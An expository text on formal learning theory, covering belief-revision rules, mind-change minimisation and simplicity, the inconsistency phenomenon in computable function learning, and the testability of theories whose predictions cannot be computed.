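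This learner converges on every possible stream. Suppose nearly all swans are white and exactly b are black. The learner never sees more than b black swans, whatever order the swans appear in. Once it has seen more than b/0.3 swans, fewer than 30% of them are black, so more than 70% are white, and it conjectures "nearly all white" from then on. With b = 10, this happens by the 34th swan. If nearly all swans are black, the same proof works with the colours exchanged.

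Defenders of conservatism can reply that the conservative learner failed because it had only two conjectures to choose from, unlike the AGM learner that solved this problem in the previous section. So conservatism about a question's answers can prevent a learner from solving a problem even when conservatism about more specific beliefs does not.

### Predicting the future by forgetting the past

According to Genin (2015), the norm behind AGM revision is to add or remove beliefs only when new information forces one to. Kelly found it astounding that nobody had asked whether rules of this kind are good at finding true beliefs. He examined rules for repeated belief revision proposed by Wolfgang Spohn, Craig Boutilier, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, among others, and found that the rules' learning power depends sharply on their details.

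Three such rules start from a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. Conditioning deletes every world that the observation contradicts. Lexicographic revision keeps those worlds but moves them below the worlds that fit the observation. Among the worlds that fit, minimal revision moves only the most plausible to the top, and it leaves the order of all the others unchanged. After one observation, all three produce the same beliefs, but they leave different rankings for the next revision.

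A simplified version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why this matters. A gemmologist examines emeralds one at a time. She knows that they are all green, all blue, or green up to some point and blue from then on. She finds "all green" most plausible, then "blue from the first on", then "blue from the second on", and so on. The first five emeralds are green and the sixth is blue.

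Under minimal revision, she now adopts "blue from the first on", the most plausible stream in which the sixth emerald is blue. She correctly predicts that every later emerald will be blue, but she also falsely believes that the first five were blue. Since her predictions keep coming true, no later observation corrects that belief. Under some strict conceptions of minimal change, a learner can predict the future only if it cannot remember the past, a problem Kelly calls inductive amnesia.

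A different ranking would not help if she ranks worlds by whole numbers, with 0 for the most plausible. To predict correctly when all emeralds are green, she must at some stage find "all green" more plausible than any other stream. If the first blue emerald then arrives at position k, she will remember the earlier green ones only if "blue from the kth on" is more plausible than every stream that turns blue sooner. This must hold for every later k, so the ranks would have to keep falling forever, which is impossible because they cannot go below 0. If she ranks all the streams equally, she remembers everything but never predicts that all emeralds are green.

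Conditioning and lexicographic revision avoid the problem, because only "blue from the sixth on" fits all six observations and both rules rank it first. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets) proves that both rules can learn everything that is learnable, provided they start from a suitable plausibility order and the observations include all and only the true data. If observations can be mistaken, lexicographic revision has an advantage, since one false report would make conditioning delete the true world permanently.

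A gemmologist using minimal revision could also keep all her observations in a notebook and revise on the whole record each time. That would prevent the amnesia, but it departs from the idea that she only has to accommodate new evidence.

### Salmon's objection

Reichenbach argued that induction is justified because it converges to the right probability if any method does. His student Wesley Salmon objected that countless other rules converge too, including absurd ones. One example is the earlier rule that reports a 100% chance of heads for the first thousand tosses and the observed frequency after that.

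Schulte shows that requiring convergence to the truth doesn't, by itself, rule out any conjecture on any finite run of data. Let δ be any learner that converges to the truth, e any finite run of data and H any hypothesis. Let δ′ conjecture H when the data are exactly e, and agree with δ on all other data. On any data stream, δ′ differs from δ at most once, so it also converges to the truth. A learner could therefore respond to a million black ravens with "not all ravens are black" and still converge to the truth.

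Learning theorists accept the proof and add a second goal, which is that the learner should change its mind as few times as possible on the way to the truth. A learner changes its mind whenever it drops a definite conjecture, whether for another conjecture or for "?". The bold learner in the raven problem changes its mind at most once, when a white raven appears. A contrary learner conjectures "not all black" after seeing only black ravens. If the ravens continue to be black, it must eventually switch to "all black" or fail on the all-black stream. A white raven can then force a second change. To keep the maximum at one, a learner that has seen only black ravens must therefore conjecture "all black" or give no opinion.

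The same reasoning applies to Goodman's question of why green emeralds should support "all emeralds are green" rather than "all emeralds are grue", where grue things are green if examined before a certain time and blue otherwise. A learner that predicts a future change to blue can be wrong twice, first when the emeralds stay green and again when a blue one appears after the learner has switched to "all green". This argument doesn't depend on vocabulary, because people who had grown up with the word "grue" would count the same changes of mind.

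### Stability and simplicity

Two theorems in Schulte's entry connect stable belief with simplicity. They are easiest to follow when each hypothesis predicts the whole stream, as in the emerald problem. To rank the hypotheses, we first remove every one that some finite run of data would establish, and give it rank 0. We then remove every hypothesis that some finite run would establish if the remaining hypotheses were the only possible ones, and give it rank 1. We continue until no more can be removed. A first blue emerald at position k establishes "blue from the kth on", so all hypotheses of this form have rank 0. Only "all green" remains, so it has rank 1.

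By the first theorem, a learner can solve the problem with at most n changes of mind exactly when this procedure removes every hypothesis and no rank exceeds n. Hypotheses with higher ranks count as simpler. By the second theorem, a reliable learner keeps the number of changes it may still need as low as possible exactly when it conjectures only the uniquely simplest hypothesis that fits the data and drops it only when the data refute it. The learner prefers simple hypotheses to avoid unnecessary changes of mind, and it need not assume that the world is simple.

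The second condition is again conservatism. The goal of stable belief can therefore justify conservatism on some problems, although the swan problem shows that conservatism is not a universal rule.

Schulte applied this analysis to particle physics. His method conjectures conservation laws that allow every observed reaction and rule out as many unobserved ones as possible, and it needs at most n changes of mind for n known particles. On the available data, its laws make the same predictions as the Standard Model's conservation laws for charge, baryon number, muon number, tau number and lepton number. Physicists already accepted the Standard Model laws, so the match supports the claim that good scientific practice serves these goals but does not test the method on new data.

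Minimising changes of mind determines what a learner may conjecture but not when. A learner that waits for a million black ravens before conjecturing "all black" still changes its mind at most once. To rule out such delays, we can also require that no other reliable learner converges at least as early on every stream and earlier on some. The learner can then never withhold its opinion, and only the bold learner meets all the requirements. But speed and stability can conflict. When two causal explanations are equally simple, a learner must wait to avoid unnecessary changes of mind, even though fast convergence requires it to pick one.

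On the swan problem, this answer to Salmon gives no guidance. No finite run of swans establishes either hypothesis, so the procedure removes nothing. We can also force any reliable learner to change its mind as often as we like, by showing it white swans until it conjectures "nearly all white", then black ones until it conjectures "nearly all black", and so on. After ten black swans, a learner with a 99% threshold would wait for the 991st white one before conjecturing "nearly all white", and neither theorem gives a reason to prefer the 70% threshold.

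### Abandoning the truth

Dropping a false conjecture for a true one is progress, so arguably not every change of mind should count against a learner. In 2015 work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Konstantin Genin and Kelly therefore count only changes from a true conjecture to a false one. A reliable learner that makes such a change must later return to the truth, so its conjectures form a cycle. The bold learner never goes through such a cycle, but the contrary learner does if it starts with "not all black", switches to "all black" after a run of black ravens, and then sees a white one.

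Genin and Kelly call one hypothesis simpler than another if any data that fit the first also fit the second, but not the other way round. A straight line is simpler than a quadratic curve in this sense. They proved that a reliable learner that avoids cycles never conjectures a hypothesis while a simpler one fits the data. To see why, suppose H₁ is simpler than H₂ and fits the data, but the learner conjectures H₂. If H₁ is true, the learner must eventually switch to it. The data at that point still fit H₂, so H₂ could be true instead, and then the learner must switch back. In that case it has left the truth for a falsehood and returned, which is a cycle.

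The goal of never abandoning the truth is easier to defend than avoiding all changes of mind, but it constrains a learner less. If all emeralds are green, a learner can predict one false change to blue after another and still meet this goal, as long as it keeps "all green" once it adopts it. On the swan problem, each hypothesis fits all finite data, so the same argument shows that every reliable learner abandons the truth on some stream.

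### Is success on every stream too much to ask?

Someone who puts coherence first can object to the demand for success on every possible stream. A coin that lands heads forever could be fair, however improbable that is, or could have a 90% chance of heads. A learner asked whether the coin is fair sees the same stream in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. If a good method had to succeed on every stream, statisticians would have no good methods for such questions. A Bayesian can instead accept failure on some streams, provided that those streams together have little or no probability. This fits the view of inductive logic that Lin attributes to Carnap and the Bayesians in *Unified Inductive Logic* (2024), that the conclusion of a good inference is true in a high proportion of the worlds where its premises are true.

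Lin answers that the standard should be the highest one achievable for the problem. The best guarantee is to settle on exactly the true answer in every possible world. If no method can provide this, we should seek a high chance of giving exactly the true answer once there are enough data. If that is also impossible, we should seek a high chance of coming close. Lin proves that the best achievable guarantee is the first for the raven problem, the second for whether a coin is fair, and the third for what its exact bias is. The second guarantee is impossible for the exact bias because there are more possible biases than finite sequences of tosses, so every learner has some biases it never gives as an answer.

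A simple test meets the second standard for the fair-coin question. After n tosses, the learner conjectures "fair" if the share of heads is within n^(−1/4) of one half, and "unfair" otherwise. For a fair coin, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a wrong verdict to 1/(4√n), which is 0.25% at 10,000 tosses and keeps falling. For any unfair coin, the margin eventually shrinks below the difference between the coin's chance of heads and one half, and the chance of the right verdict then approaches 100%. This can take a long time, since a coin with a 55% chance of heads will usually pass as fair until about 160,000 tosses.

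Under Lin's principle, statisticians can keep their standard, but a Bayesian is not excused for failing on an easier problem. In the raven problem, a learner can succeed on every stream, so by this principle a coherent learner is at fault if it starts by giving "all ravens are black" a probability of 0.

Whether a learner can converge to the truth in every possible world depends on background assumptions. In what Lin calls the hard raven problem, there may be a nonblack raven that nobody will ever observe, so no learner can do this. Glymour found a similar obstacle in neuropsychology, where researchers infer the mind's separate modules from the abilities that brain-damaged patients keep or lose. He argued that no amount of this evidence could distinguish some of the possible arrangements. Jeffrey Bub showed that a reliable method exists if we assume certain restrictions on how the modules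 connect.

Lin's principle is harder to apply when a problem allows none of the three guarantees, as with the question of whether finitely or infinitely many ravens are white. Lin mentions a weaker standard, convergence in almost all worlds in a topological sense. But a learner that always answers "infinitely many", regardless of the evidence, meets this standard, because the streams with only finitely many white ravens form a meagre set. An inquirer who wants the answer to depend on the evidence needs a requirement beyond convergence here.

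## When a program must keep a hypothesis its data refute

An ideal learner can always replace a refuted conjecture with one that fits the data. A program can do this only if it can work out which hypotheses fit, and sometimes it can't. As a result, a program can solve some problems in the limit that no data-consistent program can solve. Learning theorists call this the *inconsistency phenomenon*. Jānis Bārzdiņš announced it in 1974 and Lenore and Manuel Blum discovered it independently in 1975, but neither paper contained a proof. Rolf Wiehagen published a proof in 1976, which he and Zeugmann present in *Ignoring Data May be the Only Way to Learn Efficiently*.

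### Finding the program behind a stream

The data stream now consists of whole numbers f(0), f(1), f(2), …, and some program computes f, meaning that it outputs f(n) when given n. The learner conjectures programs and succeeds if it converges to a single program that computes f. We number all possible programs 0, 1, 2, …, so that a conjecture is also a whole number, and arrange the numbering so that programs 0 and 1 never output anything.

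Data refute a program if, on some n the learner has already seen, the program outputs a wrong value or runs forever. The learner can discover a wrong value by running the program, but it cannot always tell that a program will never stop.

Suppose the data are 3, 3, 3 and the learner has conjectured program 40, which outputs 3 for n = 0 and n = 1 but has been running for a million steps on n = 2. If the learner waits for program 40, it may wait forever. It could instead switch to a program that has already output all three values, but program 40 may be correct and merely slow, and a learner that keeps switching for this reason may never settle. *Consistent and Coherent Learning with δ-Delay* (Akama and Zeugmann, 2008) traces this dilemma to the halting problem.

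Gold proved in 1967 that no program can learn every computable function. Suppose a program S could. We build a stream by adding 0s and running S after each one, until some conjecture of S outputs 0 for the next place. This must happen, because the data so far followed by 0s forever would be a computable stream, which S would have to learn. We then put a 1 in that place, which makes the conjecture wrong, and repeat the process forever. The resulting stream is computable, since this recipe is a program, but S makes infinitely many wrong conjectures on it. Learning theorists therefore ask which classes of functions a program can learn.

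### A class that no data-consistent program can learn

Wiehagen's proof uses a class of functions, C. A function f belongs to C if at least one but only finitely many of its values are 2 or more, and the last of these is the number of a program that computes f. For example, the stream 5, 0, 812, 1, 0, 0, 1, … belongs to C if only 0s and 1s follow and program 812 computes the whole stream.

A simple program learns C by always conjecturing the most recent value of 2 or more, or 0 if there is none yet. On this stream it conjectures program 5 at first, then program 812 forever. It never runs program 5, which may output only 7s, so it may hold a conjecture that its data refute.

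Functions in C can exist only if a program's output can include the program's own number. The *recursion theorem* of the logician Stephen Kleene, which Belot calls a "magic trick", guarantees that it can. For any program P with two inputs, there is a number e such that program e, given n, outputs whatever P outputs given e and n. We can therefore write programs that use their own numbers.

To find e, let a be the number of any program with two inputs, and let d(a) be the number of the program that, given n, runs program a on a and n. We can compute d(a) from a because this only requires writing out the program, not running it. Let v be the number of the program that, given a and n, computes d(a) and runs P on d(a) and n. Then let e = d(v). Given n, program e runs program v on v and n, which runs P on e and n, as required.

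Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, use the theorem to show that for every computable function g, some program i outputs i, g(0), g(1), g(2), and so on. In this case, P outputs e when n = 0 and g(n − 1) otherwise. The same argument shows that every finite run of data begins some function in C, because the theorem gives a program e that outputs the run, then e, then 0s forever. Since programs 0 and 1 output nothing, e is at least 2.

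Suppose that a data-consistent program S learns C. Any finite run of data could come from a function in C, so S must output, for every finite run, a program that reproduces it.

By the recursion theorem, there is a program j that outputs its own number first. To compute each later value, j runs S on its outputs so far and on those outputs followed by a 0. If the extra 0 makes S change its conjecture, j outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1.

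When program j outputs 1, S also changes its conjecture. If S conjectured the same program h after both a 0 and a 1, data-consistency would require h to output both values for the same n, which is impossible. So S changes its conjecture at every step and never settles. But the stream belongs to C, because its only value of 2 or more is j, and program j computes it. This contradicts the assumption that S learns C.

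The table traces program j for a simple S. This S conjectures that the latest value will repeat forever, and keeps that conjecture as long as the value repeats.

| Data so far | Stream that S conjectures | If 0 comes next | If 1 comes next | Next output of j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j | j, j, j, j, … | S changes | S changes | 0 |
| j, 0 | j, 0, 0, 0, … | S keeps | S changes | 1 |
| j, 0, 1 | j, 0, 1, 1, … | S changes | S keeps | 0 |
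| j, 0, 1, 0 | j, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | S keeps | S changes | 1 |

The stream alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and S never predicts this. A better S could recognise the alternation, but program j contains S, so replacing S also changes j and the stream. The simple program that conjectures the most recent value that is at least 2 is right from the first datum on.

### What the proof assumes about settling

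The proof requires S to settle on a single program. Without this requirement, a learner could copy its data into its conjectures. Whenever the simple learner conjectures program i, the modified learner conjectures "output the values seen so far, and use program i for all later ones". This conjecture always fits the data, and from some point on it computes f. But its text, and so its number, changes with every new datum. Learning theorists call this weaker kind of success *behaviourally correct* learning, and a program can achieve it on C while staying data-consistent.

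Someone who wants only correct predictions doesn't need the learner to settle on one program, so one could object that the inconsistency phenomenon is only about how theories are worded. But no program can tell in general whether two programs compute the same function, so someone who sees only a learner's conjectures, which keep changing, may be unable to tell whether it has a new theory or has only restated the old one.

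Wiehagen also showed how learners can converge without checking their conjectures. By his theorem, a program can learn a class in the limit exactly when there is a list of programs that covers the class and a computable function d such that any two programs i and k on the list differ on some input no greater than d(i, k). The learner keeps program i until it finds a program k that reproduces the data up to d(i, k). Since i differs from k somewhere in that range, i must be wrong, and the learner moves on to the next program on the list. It may keep a refuted conjecture for a long time before it finds such a k.

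### A consistent learner that would solve the halting problem

Another argument applies to programs that must be data-consistent on all data, including data that no hypothesis under consideration allows. A course handout, *Project* (2014), states without proof the general result that such a program can identify only decidable languages from positive examples. A decidable language is a set for which some program can determine whether any given item belongs.

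Let K be the set of all programs that stop when run on their own text. Because of the halting problem, no program can decide membership in K, but a program can list K by running every program on its own text in parallel and printing each one that stops. A conjecture is now a program that lists a set, and it fits the data if the set contains every item seen so far. If K is the only hypothesis, learning is trivial, because the learner can always conjecture the same program that lists K.

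Suppose, however, that S learns K and is data-consistent on all data. Then there is a finite sequence σ of members of K after which S conjectures K and keeps that conjecture whatever further members it sees. If there were no such sequence, then after any finite sequence of members of K, either S's conjecture would be wrong or some further members would make S change it. We could then build a stream for K by repeatedly giving S any such members, followed by the next item from a complete list of K. S would never settle on the right answer on this stream.

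We can now decide whether any program p belongs to K by giving S the sequence σ followed by p. If p belongs to K, S keeps its conjecture. If not, p refutes that conjecture, so S must change it. S would therefore solve the halting problem, so S cannot exist.

This proof is short, but it relies on an undecidable set and on data that a learner of K would never encounter. Wiehagen's proof needs neither, since every function in C is computable and every finite run of data can occur. The handout also mentions a class of decidable languages that a program can learn, but not if the program must be data-consistent on all data.

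### Which data the requirement covers

Akama and Zeugmann compare three versions of the requirement. Under the strictest, the program must answer every finite sequence of data with a hypothesis that fits it. Under the second, the program must still answer every sequence, but its hypothesis has to fit only if the sequence could come from a function in the class. The weakest also allows the program to run forever on data from outside the class. Programs can learn more under each weaker version, as the examples in the table show.

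| Requirement | A class that programs can learn under this requirement, but not under the one above |
|---|---|
| Fit every finite run of data | – |
| Answer every run, and fit those from the class | Functions whose first value is the number of a program for them |
| Fit runs from the class, with no answer needed elsewhere | Functions for which exactly one of the first two values is such a number |
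| No data-consistency | The class C |

The functions in the second row are called *self-describing*. A program can learn them by always conjecturing a function's first value, which fits all data from the class. But no program can learn them if its conjectures must fit all data, including data from outside the class. For any such learner, program j from Wiehagen's proof computes a self-describing function on which the learner changes its conjecture infinitely often.

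For the class in the third row, the learner runs the programs named by the first two values in parallel and conjectures whichever first reproduces all the data. One of them is correct, so the search ends, and eventually only the correct one can reproduce the data. On data from outside the class, both may fail and the search may never end. To show that a program that always answers cannot learn this class, Akama and Zeugmann construct two programs, i and k, whose outputs both begin with i, k. Program i keeps adding values that make the learner change its conjecture, as long as such values exist. If the learner ever reaches a conjecture that it keeps whether 0s or 1s follow, program i continues with 0s and program k with 1s, and the conjecture cannot fit both.

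The strictest version has an advantage when we want to combine learners. Given a computable list of programs that fit all data, we can build a single program that also fits all data and learns everything they learn. The weaker versions may seem more reasonable, since a learner has no obvious reason to fit data that its background knowledge rules out, but they don't allow this construction. One program can learn the self-describing functions and another can learn the functions that are 0 from some point on, but Bārzdiņš proved that no single program can learn both classes. We can show this by taking the stream from Gold's theorem and using the recursion theorem to make its first value the number of a program that computes it.

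Wiehagen studied a weaker consistency rule, under which a learning program's hypothesis may give no output for an input already seen but may not give a wrong one. Programs that follow this rule can learn more than data-consistent programs, but not everything that unrestricted programs can learn. If the rule must hold on all data, programs that follow it can learn no more than programs that must be consistent on all data.

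### Hypotheses that a program can check

Requiring a program to be consistent with its data does not reduce what it can learn if it can check its hypotheses against those data. Wiehagen and Zeugmann state that a data-consistent program can learn a class if and only if some list of hypotheses covers the class and a program can decide, for any data from the class, whether a given hypothesis on the list fits them. If such a list exists, learning by enumeration works.

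For the converse, we use a data-consistent learner S as the checker. Each hypothesis on the new list behaves like some program z that S might conjecture, but stops giving outputs at the point where S, fed z's outputs, would drop z. To check this hypothesis against longer data, we run S on the data and see whether S keeps z. If it does, z fits the data, because S is data-consistent.

A learning program can sometimes check a hypothesis against its data even if it can't tell whether the hypothesis makes a prediction. Suppose the data stream gives the number of steps that an unknown program takes on the inputs 0, 1, 2, and so on. The learner may be unable to tell whether program i ever stops on input 5, but it can check whether program i stops after exactly 300 steps by running it for 300 steps.

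Many problems of practical interest involve families of languages for which a single program can decide whether any given string belongs to any given language in the family. Berger, Böther and colleagues (2020) note that learners of such families can in general be data-consistent. A learner given positive examples, for instance, can check whether its conjecture omits any of the data and add what is missing. A correct conjecture omits nothing, so this repair leaves it unchanged. Such repairs can spoil other good properties, such as never conjecturing a language that is too large, but Berger and colleagues give several methods that preserve such properties.

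Belot, crediting Kugel (1977), notes that data-consistent programs face further restrictions if they must also be conservative. These restrictions depend on what counts as contradicting a conjecture. If a conjecture that gives no output for a value already seen counts as contradicted, a data-consistent program can go through a checkable list and be conservative without further restrictions.

But if only a wrong output refutes a conjecture, and every finite run of data can occur, then every conjecture must give an output for the next place. Otherwise the program would have to keep the conjecture to be conservative and drop it to be data-consistent. If the next datum agrees with that output, the program must keep the conjecture, and the same reasoning applies to the place after that. Every conjecture must therefore give an output everywhere, so the program can learn only classes covered by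 a computable list of programs that always stop. Wiehagen and Zeugmann prove that a data-consistent program can learn some classes that no such list covers, including a variant of the running-time example in which every finite run of data can occur.

Conservatism alone is less restrictive. In *Learning from Informants*, Aschenbach, Kötzing and Seidel (2018) prove that when a language learner receives both positive and negative examples, requiring conservatism does not reduce what programs can learn, whereas requiring data-consistency does. They point out that data-consistency is the only requirement they study that a learner can violate just by delaying its conjectures, since a hypothesis that fits now may not fit the next datum. A program that needn't be data-consistent can repeat an old conjecture while it finishes a long computation. With positive examples only, conservatism is restrictive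 even for decidable families, because no data will ever contradict a conjecture that is too large.

### Delays and time limits

Akama and Zeugmann allow the program a delay of δ data, so each conjecture must fit everything except the δ most recent values. For each of the three versions of data-consistency, they prove that every increase in δ lets programs learn new classes.

Their examples are self-describing functions with a built-in time limit. With a delay of 3, f(n + 3) must be at least the number of steps that program f(0) takes to compute f(n). Once this value arrives, the learner can run program f(0) on n for that many steps and check whether it outputs f(n). If the program passes every such test, the learner conjectures it, and otherwise it conjectures the data so far followed by 0s. With a delay of 2, the learner would have to choose a conjecture before it received the time limit.

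No fixed delay δ is enough for the class C. We can change program j to output δ + 1 equal bits at a time. By the end of each block, the learner's conjecture has to fit the first bit of that block, so the original proof still works.

Delays also don't help a program that must fit all data if the stream contains only 0s and 1s, like a record of black and white ravens. There are only finitely many such runs of each length, so we can run the learner's conjectures on all of them and compute time limits in advance. Whatever the delay, these programs can learn a class exactly when some computable list of programs that always stop includes one for every member of the class. Akama and Zeugmann also considered requiring each conjecture to fit only the newest datum. This is just as restrictive as requiring it to fit all the data, because the conjectures made at earlier stages together give the whole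 record.

In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025), the time limits come with the data. Each observation consists of an input, its output and an upper bound on the number of steps the computation took, correct up to an unknown constant factor. With this information, a program can learn all computable functions in the limit, which is impossible from inputs and outputs alone. The learner can go through pairs of a program and a constant, rejecting a pair if the program fails to give the right output within the constant times the stated bound. Every test ends, so this learner is also data-consistent.

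Papazov and Flammarion argue that learners often see more than the results of a computation, as when a teacher works through a problem on a blackboard. They therefore also study learners that see everything a machine writes while it computes, but not its internal states. This reduces the problem to learning simpler machines with finite memory. Even so, they prove that some functions take more than a polynomial number of examples to identify, however well chosen the examples are. The results also require a record of a computation, which an ornithologist looking at ravens does not have.

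### Returning to the right program forever

*Partial identification* is a weaker form of success than settling. The learner must conjecture one correct program infinitely often and every other program only finitely often. A computable learner can achieve this for all computable functions at once. It uses a list of programs in which every function that a program can compute, including those undefined on some inputs, appears exactly once. It conjectures a program each time that program reproduces a longer beginning of the stream. Every wrong program eventually fails to do so, so only the correct one is conjectured infinitely often.

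This learner is not data-consistent, because a program may pass a test on the first ten values after the eleventh has refuted it. Jain and Stephan prove in *Consistent Partial Identification* that no data-consistent program can partially identify all computable functions. A program that must fit all data cannot partially identify even the self-describing functions. To show this, they construct a program that outputs its own number and then, at each place n, a value that makes the learner conjecture a program with a number greater than n. Such a value exists because different values force different conjectures, and only finitely many programs have numbers up to n. The learner therefore conjectures each program only finitely often.

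Programs that fit all data gain something from the weaker standard. Jain and Stephan show that they can partially identify some classes that no program can learn in the limit, even if its conjectures only have to be behaviourally correct. This result requires the values to arrive in the order f(0), f(1), f(2), and so on. If the values can arrive in any order, programs that fit all data can partially identify exactly the classes that they can learn in the limit. Order also matters for ordinary limit learning. Gunter Grieser found a class that programs fitting all data can learn when the values arrive in their natural order, but not when they arrive in an arbitrary one.

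### Ignoring data to learn quickly

Even when a program can check every hypothesis, the checks may take too long. Wiehagen and Zeugmann show this with *pattern languages*. A pattern is a string of letters and variables, such as xbx. Its language contains every string we get by replacing each variable with a non-empty string of letters, using the same string each time that variable appears. With the letters a and b, the language of xbx includes aba, bbb and abbab.

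Steffen Lange and Wiehagen devised a fast learner that keeps only the shortest strings it has seen. Suppose the right pattern is xbx and the first example is abbab. The learner conjectures the pattern abbab, which contains no variables. The next example, aba, is shorter, so the learner discards abbab and conjectures aba. This conjecture does not generate abbab, which the learner has already seen. The next example, bbb, is as long as aba. The two strings agree in the middle and differ in the same way at both ends, so the learner conjectures xbx. It ignores all longer strings from then on.

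This learner converges for every pattern and computes each conjecture in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the length of the data. It also works if the data include negative examples, which it ignores. A data-consistent learner can succeed on positive and negative examples by enumeration, since a program can decide whether a pattern generates a given string. But Wiehagen and Zeugmann prove that no such learner can compute each of its conjectures in polynomial time unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that programs can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

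The proof uses the problem of finding a pattern that generates every string in one finite set and none in another, given that such a pattern exists. This problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would imply P = NP. If we give a data-consistent learner the two sets as positive and negative examples, its next conjecture must be a pattern that separates them. A polynomial-time data-consistent learner would therefore solve the problem in polynomial time.

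The proof doesn't cover learning from positive examples alone, because a data-consistent learner could then delay the hard computation by conjecturing the pattern x, which generates every non-empty string. Wiehagen and Zeugmann only conjecture that the result still holds in that case.

A learner can compute each conjecture quickly without doing less work overall. Any data-consistent learner can do this if, after n data, it spends only n steps on each of its earlier computations and repeats the latest conjecture it has finished. It then does as much work as before but is no longer data-consistent. Lange and Wiehagen's learner does save work, because it never tests whether a pattern generates a string and needs only its previous conjecture and the new example. It is even data-consistent if the strings arrive in order of length, with strings of equal length in alphabetical order.

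The result about patterns depends on how hard it is to test whether a pattern generates a string. Where a program can test membership in polynomial time, any polynomial-time learner can be made consistent with its data and still run in polynomial time. Wiehagen and Zeugmann conjecture that even in those cases, inconsistent learners can solve some problems much faster.

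## Testing a theory whose predictions cannot be computed

The learners in the previous section had to find the right program among infinitely many. Testing a single theory seems easier. Kelly and Schulte (1995) proved in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* that a program can sometimes test a theory even if it cannot compute the theory's predictions. On a simple Popperian picture, a scientist derives the theory's next prediction, compares it with what she observes, and rejects the theory at the first mismatch. A program could work this way only if it could compute the predictions.

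Their theorem concerns a hypothesis that makes exactly one prediction for every observation. A program can refute this hypothesis with certainty, which means that it outputs "?" forever if the hypothesis is true and eventually switches to "false" if it is not. Yet no program can compute the hypothesis's predictions, even in the limit.

A tester can wait and compare an observation with later ones before judging whether it fits the theory. The natural argument that a theory with uncomputable predictions cannot be tested overlooks this. If a program got only finitely many predictions wrong, we could correct it by adding a list of the right ones, so every program must fail on infinitely many. There are therefore observations for which the tester cannot derive the prediction. If it had to judge each of these in isolation, it would have to guess whether the observation fits, and either guess would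 be wrong on some data.

### A list of arithmetical truths

Kelly and Schulte adapt David Hilbert and Paul Bernays's result about arithmetical truth. We list all arithmetical sentences that consist of a checkable statement preceded by any finite number of unbounded quantifiers, including none. Π1 statements have one such quantifier, Π2 statements have two, and so on. The nth observation reports whether the nth sentence is true, together with a whole number. If a sentence beginning "there is an n" is true, the number is the smallest such n. If a sentence beginning "for every n" is false, the number is the smallest counterexample. Otherwise, the number is 0.

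The hypothesis is that every report is correct. Exactly one data stream makes it true, which we can call the *truth stream*. A program can test the hypothesis by checking the data against four rules:

1. If a sentence has no quantifiers, its entry must agree with the program's own calculation.
2. If the entry for "there is an n such that A(n)" is "true" with the number k, then the entry for A(k) must be "true" and those for A(0), …, A(k − 1) must be "false".
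3. If the entry for "there is an n such that A(n)" is "false", then the entry for A(n) must be "false" for every n.
4. The same holds for "for every n, A(n)", with "true" and "false" exchanged.

The program also checks that the number is 0 wherever it should be. Rule 3 covers infinitely many entries, but a single "true" among them violates it, so the program can detect any violation from finitely many entries.

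Suppose a stream contains the false entry that every whole number is even.

| Sentence | Correct entry | Entry in the false stream |
|---|---|---|
| For every n there is an m such that m + m = n | false, 1 | true, 0 |
| There is an m such that m + m = 1 | false, 0 | true, 3 |
| 3 + 3 = 1 | false, 0 | false, 0 |

Given the first entry, rule 4 requires the second to be "true". A "true" there requires a number, in this case 3, and by rule 2 the entry for 3 + 3 = 1 must then also be "true". That entry is "false", so the program rejects the hypothesis. If it were "true", the program would still reject the hypothesis, because it can check the sum. The same holds for any other number in place of 3.

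The same reasoning works for longer sentences. If a stream has the wrong truth value for a sentence and breaks no rule there, it must also have the wrong value for some sentence with one quantifier fewer. For example, if "there is an n such that A(n)" is false but its entry is "true, k", the entry for A(k) must be "true", although A(k) is false. If the sentence is true but its entry is "false", every A(n) must have the entry "false", including one that is true. After finitely many steps, we reach a sentence with no quantifiers, whose truth value the program can calculate. A wrong number leads to a wrong truth value in the same way. Every stream except the truth stream therefore breaks a rule at some point.

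This proof depends on the numbers. Without them, a stream could list "there is an n such that A(n)" as true and every A(n) as false, and no finite number of entries would break a rule.

No program can compute the truth stream, even in the limit, because such a program would settle every Π2 statement in the limit, which we have seen is impossible. No arithmetical formula can define the truth stream either. If one did, we could number all the formulas with one free variable and write a formula D(n) meaning "formula number n, applied to n, is not true". If d is the number of D, then D(d) would be true if and only if it were not true, a contradiction.

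Kelly and Schulte's stream lists statements about whether programs stop, instead of ordinary sentences, but their tester works in much the same way. After n observations, it runs each comparison for n steps. If a comparison needs an entry that hasn't arrived yet, the tester outputs "?" and waits.

### Why a data-consistent tester fails

Only the truth stream makes the hypothesis true, so the first incorrect entry contradicts it, and a data-consistent tester must reject it at that point. Suppose all entries so far are correct, and the next one is "true" for the twin prime conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the tester must reject the hypothesis without waiting for a conflicting entry. Its programmer might have built in this one answer, but the tester must meet the same requirement for every sentence on the list.

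Suppose that a data-consistent program T meets this demand and gives an answer other than "false" infinitely often on the truth stream. We could then use T to compute the truth stream. To find the tenth entry, for example, we run T on each finite sequence of ten or more entries in turn until it gives an answer other than "false". T answers "false" on every sequence with an incorrect entry, so this sequence must be correct, and its tenth entry is the one we want. The search always ends, because T gives such an answer on some initial segment of the truth stream with at least ten entries. But no program can compute the truth stream, so T cannot exist.

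This proof assumes very little about T. T could wrongly reject the hypothesis infinitely often, as long as it retracted each rejection. A data-consistent program must therefore end up rejecting the hypothesis forever even when it is true.

The proof also rules out some testers that no computer could run. If an arithmetical formula described T's answers, we could turn it into one that describes the truth stream, and no such formula exists. So T cannot be a program that consults an infallible source, or *oracle*, about the halting problem, or a program with an oracle for the halting problem of those programs, and so on for any finite number of steps. The proof does not rule out a tester that can consult the truth stream itself.

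Kelly and Schulte use a second hypothesis to extend the failure to *hyperarithmetical* testers. A rule is hyperarithmetical if we can define it both by a condition of the form "there is an infinite sequence such that …" and by one of the form "for every infinite sequence, …", where the dots stand for an arithmetical condition. The truth stream is hyperarithmetical because its tenth entry, for example, is v exactly when some stream that obeys all the rules has v in that place, and also exactly when every such stream does.

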